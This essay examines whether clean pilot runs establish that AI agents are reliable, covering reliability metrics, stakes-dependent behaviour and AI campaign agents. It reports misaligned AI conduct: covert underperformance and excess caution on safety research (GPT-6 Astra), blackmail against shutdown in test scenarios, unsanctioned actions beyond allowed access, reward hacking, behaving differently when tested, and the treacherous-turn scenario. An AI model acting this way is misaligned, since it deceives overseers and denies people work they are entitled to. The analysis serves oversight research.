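A success rate also may not show how an agent's failures are distributed across tasks. For example, two agents might each succeed on half of their runs, but Agent A always succeeds on one half of the tasks and always fails on the other, while Agent B has an even chance on every task. A company could give Agent A the tasks it can do and keep the rest for employees, but it could not safely leave any task to Agent B. If testers run each task once, the two agents look the same. If they run each task five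 times, Agent A succeeds every time on half of the tasks, and Agent B does so on about 3 per cent of them.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) developed this idea into 12 measures. It divides reliability into four dimensions, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. The Princeton team includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued that AI systems will have to prove themselves in less critical work.

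| Dimension | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change or somebody rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether confidence is higher when it succeeds, and a score that combines the two |
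| Safety | How many tasks the agent completes without breaking a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The outcome consistency score is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, since both are perfectly consistent. Agent B would score 0 with enough runs. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs on every task scores only 0.36. The robustness score is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The combined predictability score, based on the Brier score, is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. An agent that is 90 per cent confident and fails therefore loses 0.81 on that task.

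They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information online and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and changes to bookings. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. They also reworded each task five ways, changed the format of the data and gave tools a 20 per cent chance of failing.

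Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, although accuracy rose much more. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for every model, so agents that could do a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to take similar actions on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

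The agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats but, surprisingly, many did worse when the instructions were reworded. A pilot in which a few trained employees write all the requests could miss this weakness. Calibration, the match between confidence and success, improved noticeably in recent models. The ability to tell likely successes from likely failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. That ability matters if an organisation wants its agent to refer doubtful cases to a person.

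Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. Their safety score has a similar problem. It equals 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a grave one as 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4 per cent of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a grave one in 1 per cent. A finance director would want to see the rate and the severity separately, and the team also reports them that way.

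The rule of three also applies to this study. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 runs, so even a model with no violations would have an upper bound of about 2.3 per cent on its violation rate, and repeated runs of one task are hardly independent. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which their makers have since superseded. The results are better evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge than a guide to any current agent.

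Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent leaves a sandboxed pilot, with stricter requirements for agents that act without approval. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, but they would not let it work alone.

### A record belongs to one version

These calculations assume that the agent stays the same. As Alenezi notes, the company that supplies the underlying model may update it, so an agent never reaches a final, stable state. If the shop changes the model after 1,250 clean refunds, the bound of 0.24 per cent applies only to the old agent.

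Repairs raise the same difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it could be. Engineers can gain confidence in the repaired version by running it for a long time without failure, but they have to start the count again. This is a problem for pilots, since finding and repairing faults is one of their main purposes. The shop can replay its old cases on the new version, which takes little effort and would expose many regressions. It can't count the replay as 1,250 fresh trials, because the developers may have adjusted the agent until it passed those cases.

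An organisation also can't apply one model's pilot record to a different model. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent passes a check without doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives results ranging from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, over 25 scenarios, to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent. A company that piloted an agent built on Claude Opus 5.5, then switched to Gemini 3.8 Flash to save money and relied on the old pilot, could end up with an agent that cheats about 15 times as often.

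TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents have many opportunities to cheat in a day's work. With 20 opportunities a day, an agent with a rate of 0.8 per cent would cheat about once every six days. But twenty-five scenarios are not a random sample of anyone's work, so an organisation would still have to measure the rate on its own tasks.

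### Evidence from outside the pilot

Supporters of pilots can accept the arithmetic and reply that nobody should rely on a clean run alone. The shop will usually know something about the agent beforehand, from simulated cases, shadow mode or similar agents elsewhere. If it treats this earlier evidence as equivalent to 10,000 clean cases, adding the 1,250 from the pilot gives an upper bound of 3/11,250, or about 0.027 per cent, which is one-ninth of the bound from the pilot alone.

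But the bound would have been 0.03 per cent without any pilot. Nearly all the confidence comes from the assumption that the earlier cases are as informative as real ones. In Littlewood and Strigini's more extreme example, an observer who wants to expect a million hours before a failure, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing begins.

They are also sceptical of relying on a developer's past successes. If an observer starts with no opinion and sees *n* products out of *n* succeed, the probability that the next will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes give 90 per cent, which is far too low for critical work. Even that figure holds only if the new product resembles the old ones, and software engineers had no convincing way to measure this resemblance.

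Stress tests can get more information from fewer cases by concentrating on rare ones. Suppose one refund request in 1,000 involves a foreign currency. A pilot of 1,250 cases would include about one. Testers could instead write 300 such requests, and if the agent handled them all correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate for foreign currencies would be 1 per cent. Since these requests are only a thousandth of the total, failures on them would add at most 1 in 100,000 to the overall failure rate. An ordinary pilot would need about 300,000 cases to include 300 of these requests.

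This works only for the kinds of case that the testers think of, and they must also know how common those cases are and write realistic examples. The dangerous cases are hard to find in software. An engineer who loads a bridge with twice its normal traffic learns something about every lighter load. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software has no comparable scale of stress, because it fails on particular combinations of events that may look ordinary.

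The shop could also make high reliability unnecessary. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines did not allow designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Plant designers who needed a lower risk had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. The shop can do the same with a payment system that independently checks each refund against the price of the order. If the agent attempts a serious overpayment in at most 0.24 per cent of cases, and the check misses one attempt in 240, the combined rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The shop could establish the first figure with 1,250 clean cases, and the second with about 720 deliberate overpayments if the check catches them all.

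Multiplying the two rates assumes that the agent and the check fail independently. In experiments where separate teams wrote programs for the same task, the programs failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. A second language model that reads the same misleading email as the agent may well make the same mistake. A simple rule in the payment system is less likely to, since it never reads the email. But such a rule can prevent only harms that software can recognise, and it can't detect whether the agent was rude to a grieving customer.

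A safety case combines these kinds of evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The shop might claim that its agent is very unlikely to send anyone more than $50 in error during the next year. It would support the claim with tests of the payment limit, stress tests of unusual orders and a plan for monitoring changes to the model. The pilot would support one part of the argument, that ordinary mistakes are rare enough for staff to handle. Reviewers could then see which conclusions depend on the pilot and which would still hold if the pilot turned out to be unrepresentative.

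The main danger is that a tidy argument makes weak evidence look stronger than it is. Littlewood and Strigini complained that engineers usually combined different kinds of evidence informally and often unconvincingly. They considered rigorously combining a developer's good record with a long faultless test, and found that this increased confidence only modestly.

They also described a cautious way to handle doubtful assumptions, by supposing that the system fails whenever one is false. If the shop's claim depends on its later customers resembling its pilot customers, and it is 99 per cent sure that they will, this method leaves at least a 1 per cent chance that the claim is wrong. More error-free refunds for the same customers would not reduce that chance. The shop would do better to pilot the agent with different customers, or to limit the claim to the kind of customers already in the pilot.

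## The objection that behaviour changes when the stakes rise

Statistics from clean pilot runs apply to high-stakes work only if the agent behaves there as it did in the pilot. The objection is that it may behave differently when more is at stake, in which case adding more low-stakes tasks to the pilot doesn't help.

Suppose that before the pilot the shop sees an 80 per cent chance that the refund agent is sound, a 15 per cent chance that it has an ordinary fault that spoils 1 per cent of cases of any size, and a 5 per cent chance that it has a fault that appears only with large refunds. After 250 small refunds without a failure, the chance of the ordinary fault falls to 1.4 per cent. The chance of the large-refund fault rises slightly, to 5.8 per cent, because an agent with that fault produces the same clean record as a sound one. With more clean refunds that chance levels off at 5.9 per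 cent (0.05/0.85), so no number of small refunds can make the shop more than about 94 per cent sure that the agent is sound.

The 5 per cent is the shop's guess, though, and the objection is only as strong as the reasons for expecting such faults.

### Why behaviour might change

An agent might handle a request to refund $20,000 differently from a request to refund $20, because the amount is part of its input. It might check the larger claim more carefully, or it might do something harmful that it wouldn't do for $20.

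An agent can also do worse on large refunds without detecting that the stakes are higher, because these refunds tend to be a different kind of work. A claim for $20,000 probably comes from a business with a negotiated contract and several deliveries, and the agent may lack the skill to handle it. The shop can check this by running the agent in shadow mode on large claims.

Attackers respond to the stakes too. Say a thief spends $5,000 developing a prompt injection that works on 2 per cent of attempts. Against an agent that can pay out $20, each attempt earns 40 cents on average, so the thief needs 12,500 attempts to recover the cost. Against an agent that can pay out $50,000, each attempt earns $1,000 on average, so five are enough. The agent is equally easy to fool in both cases, but a pilot with a $20 limit would probably attract no serious attacks. Shadow mode doesn't help, since there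 is nothing to steal. The shop would have to hire people to attack the agent and measure how often they succeed.

These remedies may not show whether the agent responds to the stakes themselves, because an agent that can tell shadow mode or a staged attack from real work might also behave differently in those tests.

### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of an AI that notices when the stakes have risen. He described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down or retrain it, and turns on them once it is strong enough that they can't stop it.

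Bostrom imagined how this could happen after years of good results. AI systems come to run trains, cars, factory robots and military vehicles. At first there are accidents, such as a driverless truck driving into oncoming traffic and a drone firing on civilians. Investigators blame the systems' poor judgement, so developers build smarter ones, and accidents become rarer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Those who predicted disaster have been wrong many times, and whole industries depend on further progress. Then a team builds an AI far more capable than any before it, tests it in a sandbox, sees it cooperate and releases it, with disastrous results.

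The safety records in the story are genuine but misleading, because the earlier systems failed through incompetence, which greater intelligence corrects. If a system's goals conflict with its makers' goals, greater intelligence also makes it better at working out when cooperation serves its own goals.

Bostrom's treacherous turn doesn't always require earlier deception. He also imagined an AI whose final goal is to please its sponsor. While its abilities are limited, it does this best by being helpful. Once it is more capable, it finds that it could produce more pleasure by interfering directly with the sponsor's brain. If it is already too powerful to stop, it does so, and if not, it may hide the idea until it is. Its good conduct before it had the idea was sincere, so even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing in a pilot run during that time.

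A clean pilot can end this way only if the agent has a goal that conflicts with its operator's and persists from one task to the next. That is a substantial assumption about a refund agent that starts each ticket with the same instructions and no memory of the last one, because it would have to come up with the same plan again on every ticket. The assumption is more plausible for an agent that works for weeks and keeps notes.

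In the deceptive version, the agent must also work out that if it misbehaves now, it will lose a better chance later. Language models can describe this strategy because people have discussed Bostrom's book at length in public, but that isn't evidence that the models are disposed to follow it.

The plan then depends on the agent recognising a real opportunity, since it could miss one or expose itself by acting during a test. The agent also has to avoid slips until then, possibly over millions of sessions, so clumsy early systems should give developers some warning. But if developers respond by training away the visible misbehaviour without changing the underlying goal, they may only make the next system harder to catch.

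Finally, Bostrom's full version of the argument requires a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that nobody can resist, and no shop's refund agent has one. A much weaker version requires only one large payment that nobody can recover. That version is relevant to ordinary businesses, but the disaster it describes is much smaller.

A common complaint about this argument is that no amount of good behaviour could count against it. An employer could use the same reasoning to distrust a bookkeeper who has been honest for 20 years. But employers have other grounds for trust, such as references, the law and a lifetime's experience of how people behave. The shop has less of this for an agent, but it can run the same agent thousands of times from the same starting point, changing one detail at a time, which no employer can do with a person.

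### The King Lear problem

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related argument that depends less on plotting. In *AI safety seems hard to measure* (2022), he argued that an AI's good behaviour while people are in control doesn't show how it would behave if it were in control. He named the problem after Shakespeare's King Lear, who gives his realm to the two daughters who flatter him and finds that they treat him cruelly once they have it.

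Karnofsky distinguishes this from the "Lance Armstrong problem", named after the cyclist who used drugs for years while appearing unusually clean. Better tests could have caught Armstrong because he was already breaking the rules. Before Lear gave his daughters the kingdom, they may have had nothing to hide, and perhaps didn't know themselves what they would do with it.

The objection rests on the claim that behaviour depends on the options available. While people are in control, they can correct an AI that misbehaves, so it may behave well more because of this check than because of its character. People can find out how it behaves without the check only by removing it, and by then it may be too late to act on what they learn.

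The claim about options could be wrong, because training might give an AI habits that hold however much power it has. The conclusion that bad conduct would appear too late to correct also fails if people can hand over power gradually and take it back. The shop can raise its agent's limit from $20 to $50 and then to $200, watching what happens each time. This works if bad conduct grows with power, but not if it begins only above the highest limit the shop can safely test.

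Karnofsky was concerned with AIs taking control from people altogether, but the shop can withdraw its agent's permissions at any time. The problem is more serious for an organisation that has dismissed the staff who knew how to do the work, because it may no longer be able to take the work back.

### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, correct or not, that it may be in a test. It is a rough stand-in for awareness of stakes, because mistakes in a test usually have no consequences outside it. The think tank IAPS, in *Evaluation Awareness*, describes how it can distort results. A model may do worse than it could on a test of dangerous abilities, or seem more honest or cooperative on a test of conduct than it would be in use.

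Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested how 16 models from several developers behaved when given a harmless business goal and access to email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. The researchers recorded whether the model used the affair to blackmail the executive. In one variation, they told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It attempted blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was being tested.

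That is a large difference, and in the direction that worries critics of pilots. But the researchers sorted the runs by whether the model said the scenario was real or a test, rather than assigning them to those conditions, so whatever led it to call a scenario real may also have made blackmail more likely. Every run was fictional, in a scenario designed to put the model under pressure, and Anthropic knew of no case of such behaviour in real use. The result is a reason to distrust clean test results, but it is weaker evidence about an agent doing routine work, such as dealing with cracked kettles.

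Newer models mention more often that they might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10 to 15 per cent of cases in behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for earlier models, according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published newer findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96 per cent of runs in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

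These figures don't show a trend, because the tests differed and considering a possibility isn't the same as believing it. A rate of 96 per cent also makes the effect harder to measure. Anthropic could compare runs in which Claude Opus 4 called the scenario real with runs in which it didn't, but when a model raises the question almost every time, very few runs are left for comparison.

Evidence that a model noticed a test does not show that it behaved differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it notices a test. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to look for signs that test awareness had shaped a concrete choice. It found them in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 per cent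 for Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether test awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

An improvement is hard to interpret without that information. In an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network while it had internet access. In 9 of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains this, as XenoSpectrum reported in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

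### The same code under two descriptions

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) provides a better-controlled comparison. In August, staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra was adding unnecessary prerequisites to safety research, abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One project stalled for days until the researcher switched to another model.

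The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* that OpenAI investigated by making pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their variable and function names, comments and documentation. One version looked like safety research and the other like research to make models more capable. Researchers scored the work against a list of items that Astra couldn't see. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items in the safety version and 16 per cent in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

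The gap was still 5 percentage points after the researchers excluded runs in which Astra openly refused, and 4.7 points after they also excluded runs in which its written reasoning included a decision to withhold help. It shrank to 0.75 points only when they removed every run with even a brief ethical doubt. This links the doubts to the poorer work but doesn't prove that they caused it, since runs with doubts may differ in other ways.

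An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI thinks excessive caution is the most likely explanation. It found no sign in Astra's reasoning that the model was hiding its abilities in order to influence its own release, or strategically obstructing safety research, but it couldn't rule out motives that didn't appear in the reasoning.

A model deceives deliberately if it creates a false impression to serve some aim. If its work changes with the wording but no aim is involved, it is only sensitive to context. Astra doesn't clearly fit either description. Its poorer work may have come from unease about the subject, but in some cases its reasoning included a decision not to tell the user that it was holding back.

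Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* collects comments from researchers who disagreed about how much this matters. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" thought the model was uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to break rules, and saw little malice in its behaviour. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. Nanda's point seems right for anyone running a pilot, because a refusal appears in the record, while covert underperformance looks like the result of a hard task.

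An earlier AISI study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 often openly refused to take part in the research.

How an organisation should look for a change in behaviour depends on what causes it. If Astra was reacting to wording, testers can vary the wording and measure the result, as OpenAI did. But a model that was deliberately deceiving them might recognise the reworded tasks as a test and do them all well.

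### Real work with little at stake

An organisation that had piloted Astra on ordinary coding might have had no warning that it would do poor safety research. In employees' everyday use, Astra's reasoning included a decision to withhold help without saying so in 0.11 per cent of requests for capabilities research and 0.25 per cent of requests for safety research. A pilot of 250 requests would have a 24 per cent chance of including at least one such case at the lower rate and a 47 per cent chance at the higher rate. Someone would also have to recognise it, and OpenAI's monitors failed to flag the behaviour as misalignment in most of the sessions that first worried its staff.

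The pilot does have an advantage over every simulated test, because its work is real. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen examined how much this matters in a study described by Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They took six models' results on a test of whether the models respect warnings and compared them with comparable real sessions from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

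All six models did worse in the test than in real sessions, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, whereas critics of testing usually fear that models will do better when tested. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test attempts but in only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real sessions. Their success depended most on what they took the test to be about. They succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they correctly inferred that it concerned warnings, but in 22.8 per cent when they inferred that it concerned resistance to prompt injection, perhaps because a planted warning then looked like something they should ignore.

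Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched the tests to real sessions only approximately and that six models are a small sample. Still, their results favour pilots over simulations. The results also suggest that evaluation awareness doesn't simply make models behave better, since a model that guesses wrongly about a test can do worse than it would at work.

Real work doesn't remove the problem entirely, because models sometimes suspected a test in real sessions too. Mistaking real work for a test can be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which evaluators told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A company running a live pilot therefore shouldn't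 tell its agent that the work is a simulation.

None of these experiments changed only the stakes. Anthropic compared cases by whether the model described the scenario as real, Hsu and Arnesen compared behaviour in tests with behaviour in use, and OpenAI varied the apparent purpose of matched tasks. An agent that behaves differently in a test might still handle a $20 refund and a $20,000 refund the same way.

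The shop could test this directly by copying real refund requests, changing only the sums, and running both versions without making any payments. If the agent decided 1 per cent of the small claims wrongly and 3 per cent of the large ones, about 765 claims of each size would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The test could reveal whether the amount alone affected the agent's decisions. It might miss a change in behaviour if the agent recognised the edited claims as a test, and it wouldn't measure what attackers would do.

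### Whether engineers can detect deception

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the treacherous turn by treating deception as an engineering problem. They accept that leading models have shown deceptive behaviour, but expect developers to address it before and during use. Developers already test for deception, and better AI makes it easier to detect as well as possible in the first place. They can also inspect a model's internals, which gives them an advantage over the system they are checking. Protections outside the model, such as a payment limit, add further defence.

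The Astra episode partly supports them. Staff noticed the problem through everyday work, and OpenAI measured it in an experiment. The company found that the gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. But it didn't establish the exact cause, and the discovery depended on experts who knew the work well enough to doubt the model's excuses. A shop that sees its agent reject a complicated claim may not have anyone who knows enough to question the rejection.

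Critics reply that detection methods may not keep up. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to limit the harm from misaligned AI, argues that current assessments might not catch a model consistently working against its developers. It proposes measuring how well a model could avoid detection and using that to decide how far to trust a clean result. When the testing organisation Apollo Research examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, the model showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

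Developers and government testers share some of these doubts. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (AISI, 2026) that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

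So Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about the kind of problem this is but too confident about when engineers will solve it. The critics' doubts apply mainly to judgements about what a model would do given the chance, and much less to limits on what it can do. A $50 payment cap works equally well against an honest mistake and a deliberate theft. But it gives less protection once the shop raises it, usually because the pilot went well.

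## Whether political campaigning is a lower-stakes use

In 2026, Higher Ground Labs, an investor in technology for progressive campaigns, invited companies to build AI agents for American elections. It wanted campaigns to use the agents in that year's midterms so that it could learn from the results and expand what worked for the 2028 presidential election. The plan resembles a controlled pilot in that a smaller election comes before a larger one, but the midterms decide who sits in Congress, so they suit a pilot only if the agents do work in which mistakes do little harm.

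Higher Ground Labs accepted only companies and preferred those with at least a basic working product. Applicants had to offer something that campaigns could use in 2026, define the problem it solved and measure outcomes such as hours saved. They also had to state what their agents would and would not do. Successful companies would receive investment, coaching and introductions to customers. Applications closed on 7 June and Higher Ground Labs planned to decide in July, which would leave successful companies three to four months before the election on 3 November.

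Higher Ground Labs (2026) reported in a post about California's June primary that more than 50 companies had applied. It was still assessing the finalists and did not name them. As of early December, it did not appear to have announced which companies it chose or how their agents performed.

Higher Ground Labs told applicants to expect "high stakes for errors" and "limited supervision capacity" in campaigning, and warned that agents often act faster than people can review. It meant these as reasons to build reliable products, but they are also reasons to keep agents away from voters at first, since a campaign with few supervisors is less able to notice mistakes.

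Its main argument for going ahead was that abstaining has downsides too, because conservative groups already use these systems at scale. Republicans were roughly 20 percentage points ahead in adopting AI, according to data from the American Association of Political Consultants. But that lead covers all kinds of AI, and consultants use AI mainly for internal tasks, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). A progressive campaign could probably close much of the gap without letting an agent contact voters.

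The midterms also provide a little evidence about what campaigns lose by not using AI-generated ads. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that at least $187 million was spent on them. More than 90 per cent of that supported Republican candidates, many of whom lost, and strategists thought the ads had made little difference. This is weak evidence about agents, because an election result can't isolate the effect of ads, and ads, unlike agents, don't hold conversations. But the argument against abstaining from AI applies equally to both parties. If each deploys agents because the other does, neither is waiting for evidence that the agents are reliable.

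### How a voter-texting agent works

Texting agents are the best-documented campaign agents that deal directly with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how two vendors, Convos and the Democratic firm Vector Political, operate them.

The campaign first supplies approved material, such as its website, speeches and press releases. Tom Carroll, who founded Convos, says the Convos agent will discuss only this material. Keeping the agent off the open web makes invented answers less likely, but the model still composes each reply and can misstate the documents it was given.

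Republican strategist Eric Wilson told NPR in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* that a person almost always writes and sends the opening text. Convos advises campaigns to keep that text to a sentence, an introduction and a question. If the voter answers, the agent takes over. At Vector, a second model checks the agent's replies for incorrect information. It may catch a reply that contradicts the approved material, but it can also make the same mistakes as the first model.

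Whether voters know they are texting a machine depends on the campaign and the state. As of July 2026, California and North Dakota required campaigns to disclose this in the first message, but most states had no such rule. CBS tried a Convos demonstration modelled on Donald Trump's 2024 campaign but not connected with it. The opening text came from "an Agent from the Trump 2024 team", which could easily mean a person. When CBS asked whether it was a campaign worker, the agent said it was a digital assistant.

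As the conversation continues, Convos scores the voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (eager to work for the campaign). The campaign uses the scores to decide whom to contact again, and it can also read the conversations.

Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia, received a transcript, summary and score for each of his chatbot's text conversations with voters. His campaign says it told voters at the start that they were texting with a chatbot, and it planned to have human phone bankers follow up. Parsi himself called everyone who had expressed concern about the tool and many of the people it had rated as strongly opposed to him. Those calls gave him a chance to hear about mistakes that weren't evident in the transcripts.

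Parsi's campaign reported that it sent 23,000 texts and that about 400 people, or 1.7 per cent, had a back-and-forth conversation with the agent. Vector says it sent more than 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 per cent. It earlier told NPR that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond, so presumably many who reply don't go on to have a conversation, perhaps because they only want the texts to stop. Vector also says 10 to 20 per cent of those who reply stay for at least an hour.

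Convos says it helped 10 campaigns in 2025 and had reached about 50 by July 2026, halfway to its target for the year. Convos and Vector are selling a service, so they have reason to choose flattering figures. Parsi was a customer and described himself as "personally pretty against AI", but his figures are still a campaign's account of its own work. All these figures measure activity or engagement, and none is an error rate. A campaign that wanted to learn whether it was safe to expand its agent's use would have to check a sample of the agent's answers for accuracy.

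### Five campaign tasks

The stakes of campaign work vary a great deal between tasks. Suppose a campaign considers an agent for five of them.

| Task | Worst plausible mistake | Can staff undo it? | Reach | Consent | Lower-stakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor research | The agent confuses two people or exposes private details | They can correct a profile but not recall a leak | One donor, or the whole database in a leak | Donors may not expect an agent to research them | Yes, if the agent only reads public records |
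| Volunteer scheduling | Nobody covers a shift | Usually, with a phone call | A few volunteers | Volunteers expect the campaign to contact them and can agree to the trial | Yes |
| Drafting thank-you notes | A note has the wrong name or amount | Easily, before somebody sends it | One donor, or many if a template is wrong | Donors usually expect a reply | Yes, while a person sends the notes |
| Answering policy questions | The agent invents a promise or misstates an opponent's record | Only in part, and not after the vote | Thousands of conversations a day | Most recipients never asked for the text | No |
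| Telling people how to vote | A voter misses a deadline and cannot vote | Not after the deadline | Everyone who asks, if the agent has a rule wrong | Voters want an answer but haven't agreed to test an agent | No |

Volunteer scheduling is the best place for a campaign to start piloting an AI agent. If the agent sends a volunteer to a locked office, the volunteer will complain the same day and the campaign can fix the mistake. The campaign can also ask volunteers beforehand whether they mind taking part in the pilot.

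Thank-you notes and donor research are lower-stakes only under the conditions in the table, and vendors have an incentive to remove those conditions. Higher Ground Labs gives the example of a useful agent that researches a donor, personalises a message, sends it at the right time, tracks the response and updates the campaign's records. Each step may look minor on its own, but when the agent performs all of them, nobody reads the note before the donor does, and a mistake about the donor's identity can pass into the message and then into the database.

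Some campaigns already use AI for internal work with similar stakes. One congressional campaign in California connected its field database to Claude so that staff could ask plain-language questions about it. If the system can only read the data, a wrong answer might send canvassers to the wrong street and waste an afternoon, but they would probably notice the mistake.

The texting agents mainly answer policy questions, and the stakes of that work are harder to classify. A wrong answer about a candidate's position on a local road does little damage, but voters will also ask the same agent about abortion, immigration and the opponent's voting record. The campaign can't control which questions they ask, so it has to judge the task by the more serious ones unless it can reliably send those to a person.

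### The case for treating campaigns as lower-stakes

Supporters can reply that a campaign already restricts the conversation. The agent works from approved material on a limited set of subjects, and it cannot pay anyone, change a medical record or cast a vote. Voters can ignore the text or reply STOP, and almost none of the people Parsi contacted had a conversation with the agent.

Much of the work is also familiar. The American Prospect's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) describes AI in campaigning as another step in a computerisation that began decades ago. Tech for Campaigns, a group that works with Democrats, says AI cut the time it spent drafting fundraising appeals in 2024 by one-third. Appeals written by a model may annoy recipients about as much as those written by a person.

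A texting agent might even be an improvement for some voters. Jessica Alter, a co-founder of Tech for Campaigns, argues that campaigns should listen to people who would rather talk to a chatbot than to a stranger at their door. But she doubts that campaigns should use AI to rescue texting, which people already hate.

Human volunteers make mistakes too. They forget the candidate's position, improvise and sometimes argue with voters. A fair test would give volunteers and the agent the same questions and compare their answers. A campaign could do this without texting any voters.

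Short election cycles help in some respects. They give the pilot an end date, and campaigns can try the agent in primaries and local races before using it in a national campaign. But staff may not discover until after the election that the agent misdescribed a tax proposal. They could then apologise, but voters couldn't change their votes.

The two years between federal elections also limit what a campaign can carry over from one election to the next. A vendor that pilots an agent in 2026 will probably use a different model by 2028, so it would need to build a new track record. It could still reuse its test questions, its logs of past failures and its rules for handing conversations to staff. Higher Ground Labs seems to expect such changes, since it wants companies that adapt as the technology changes rather than build to a fixed specification.

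Whether people can serve as a fallback depends on how many conversations there are. If reading a transcript takes five minutes, Parsi's staff could read all 400 in about 33 hours. Vector's 35,000 would take about 2,900 hours, or roughly 73 weeks for one person working 40 hours a week. Vector's clients can divide that work among themselves, but a candidate with two paid employees can't read thousands of transcripts in October. Campaigns can review samples or ask another model to flag doubtful answers, but they will miss some errors either way.

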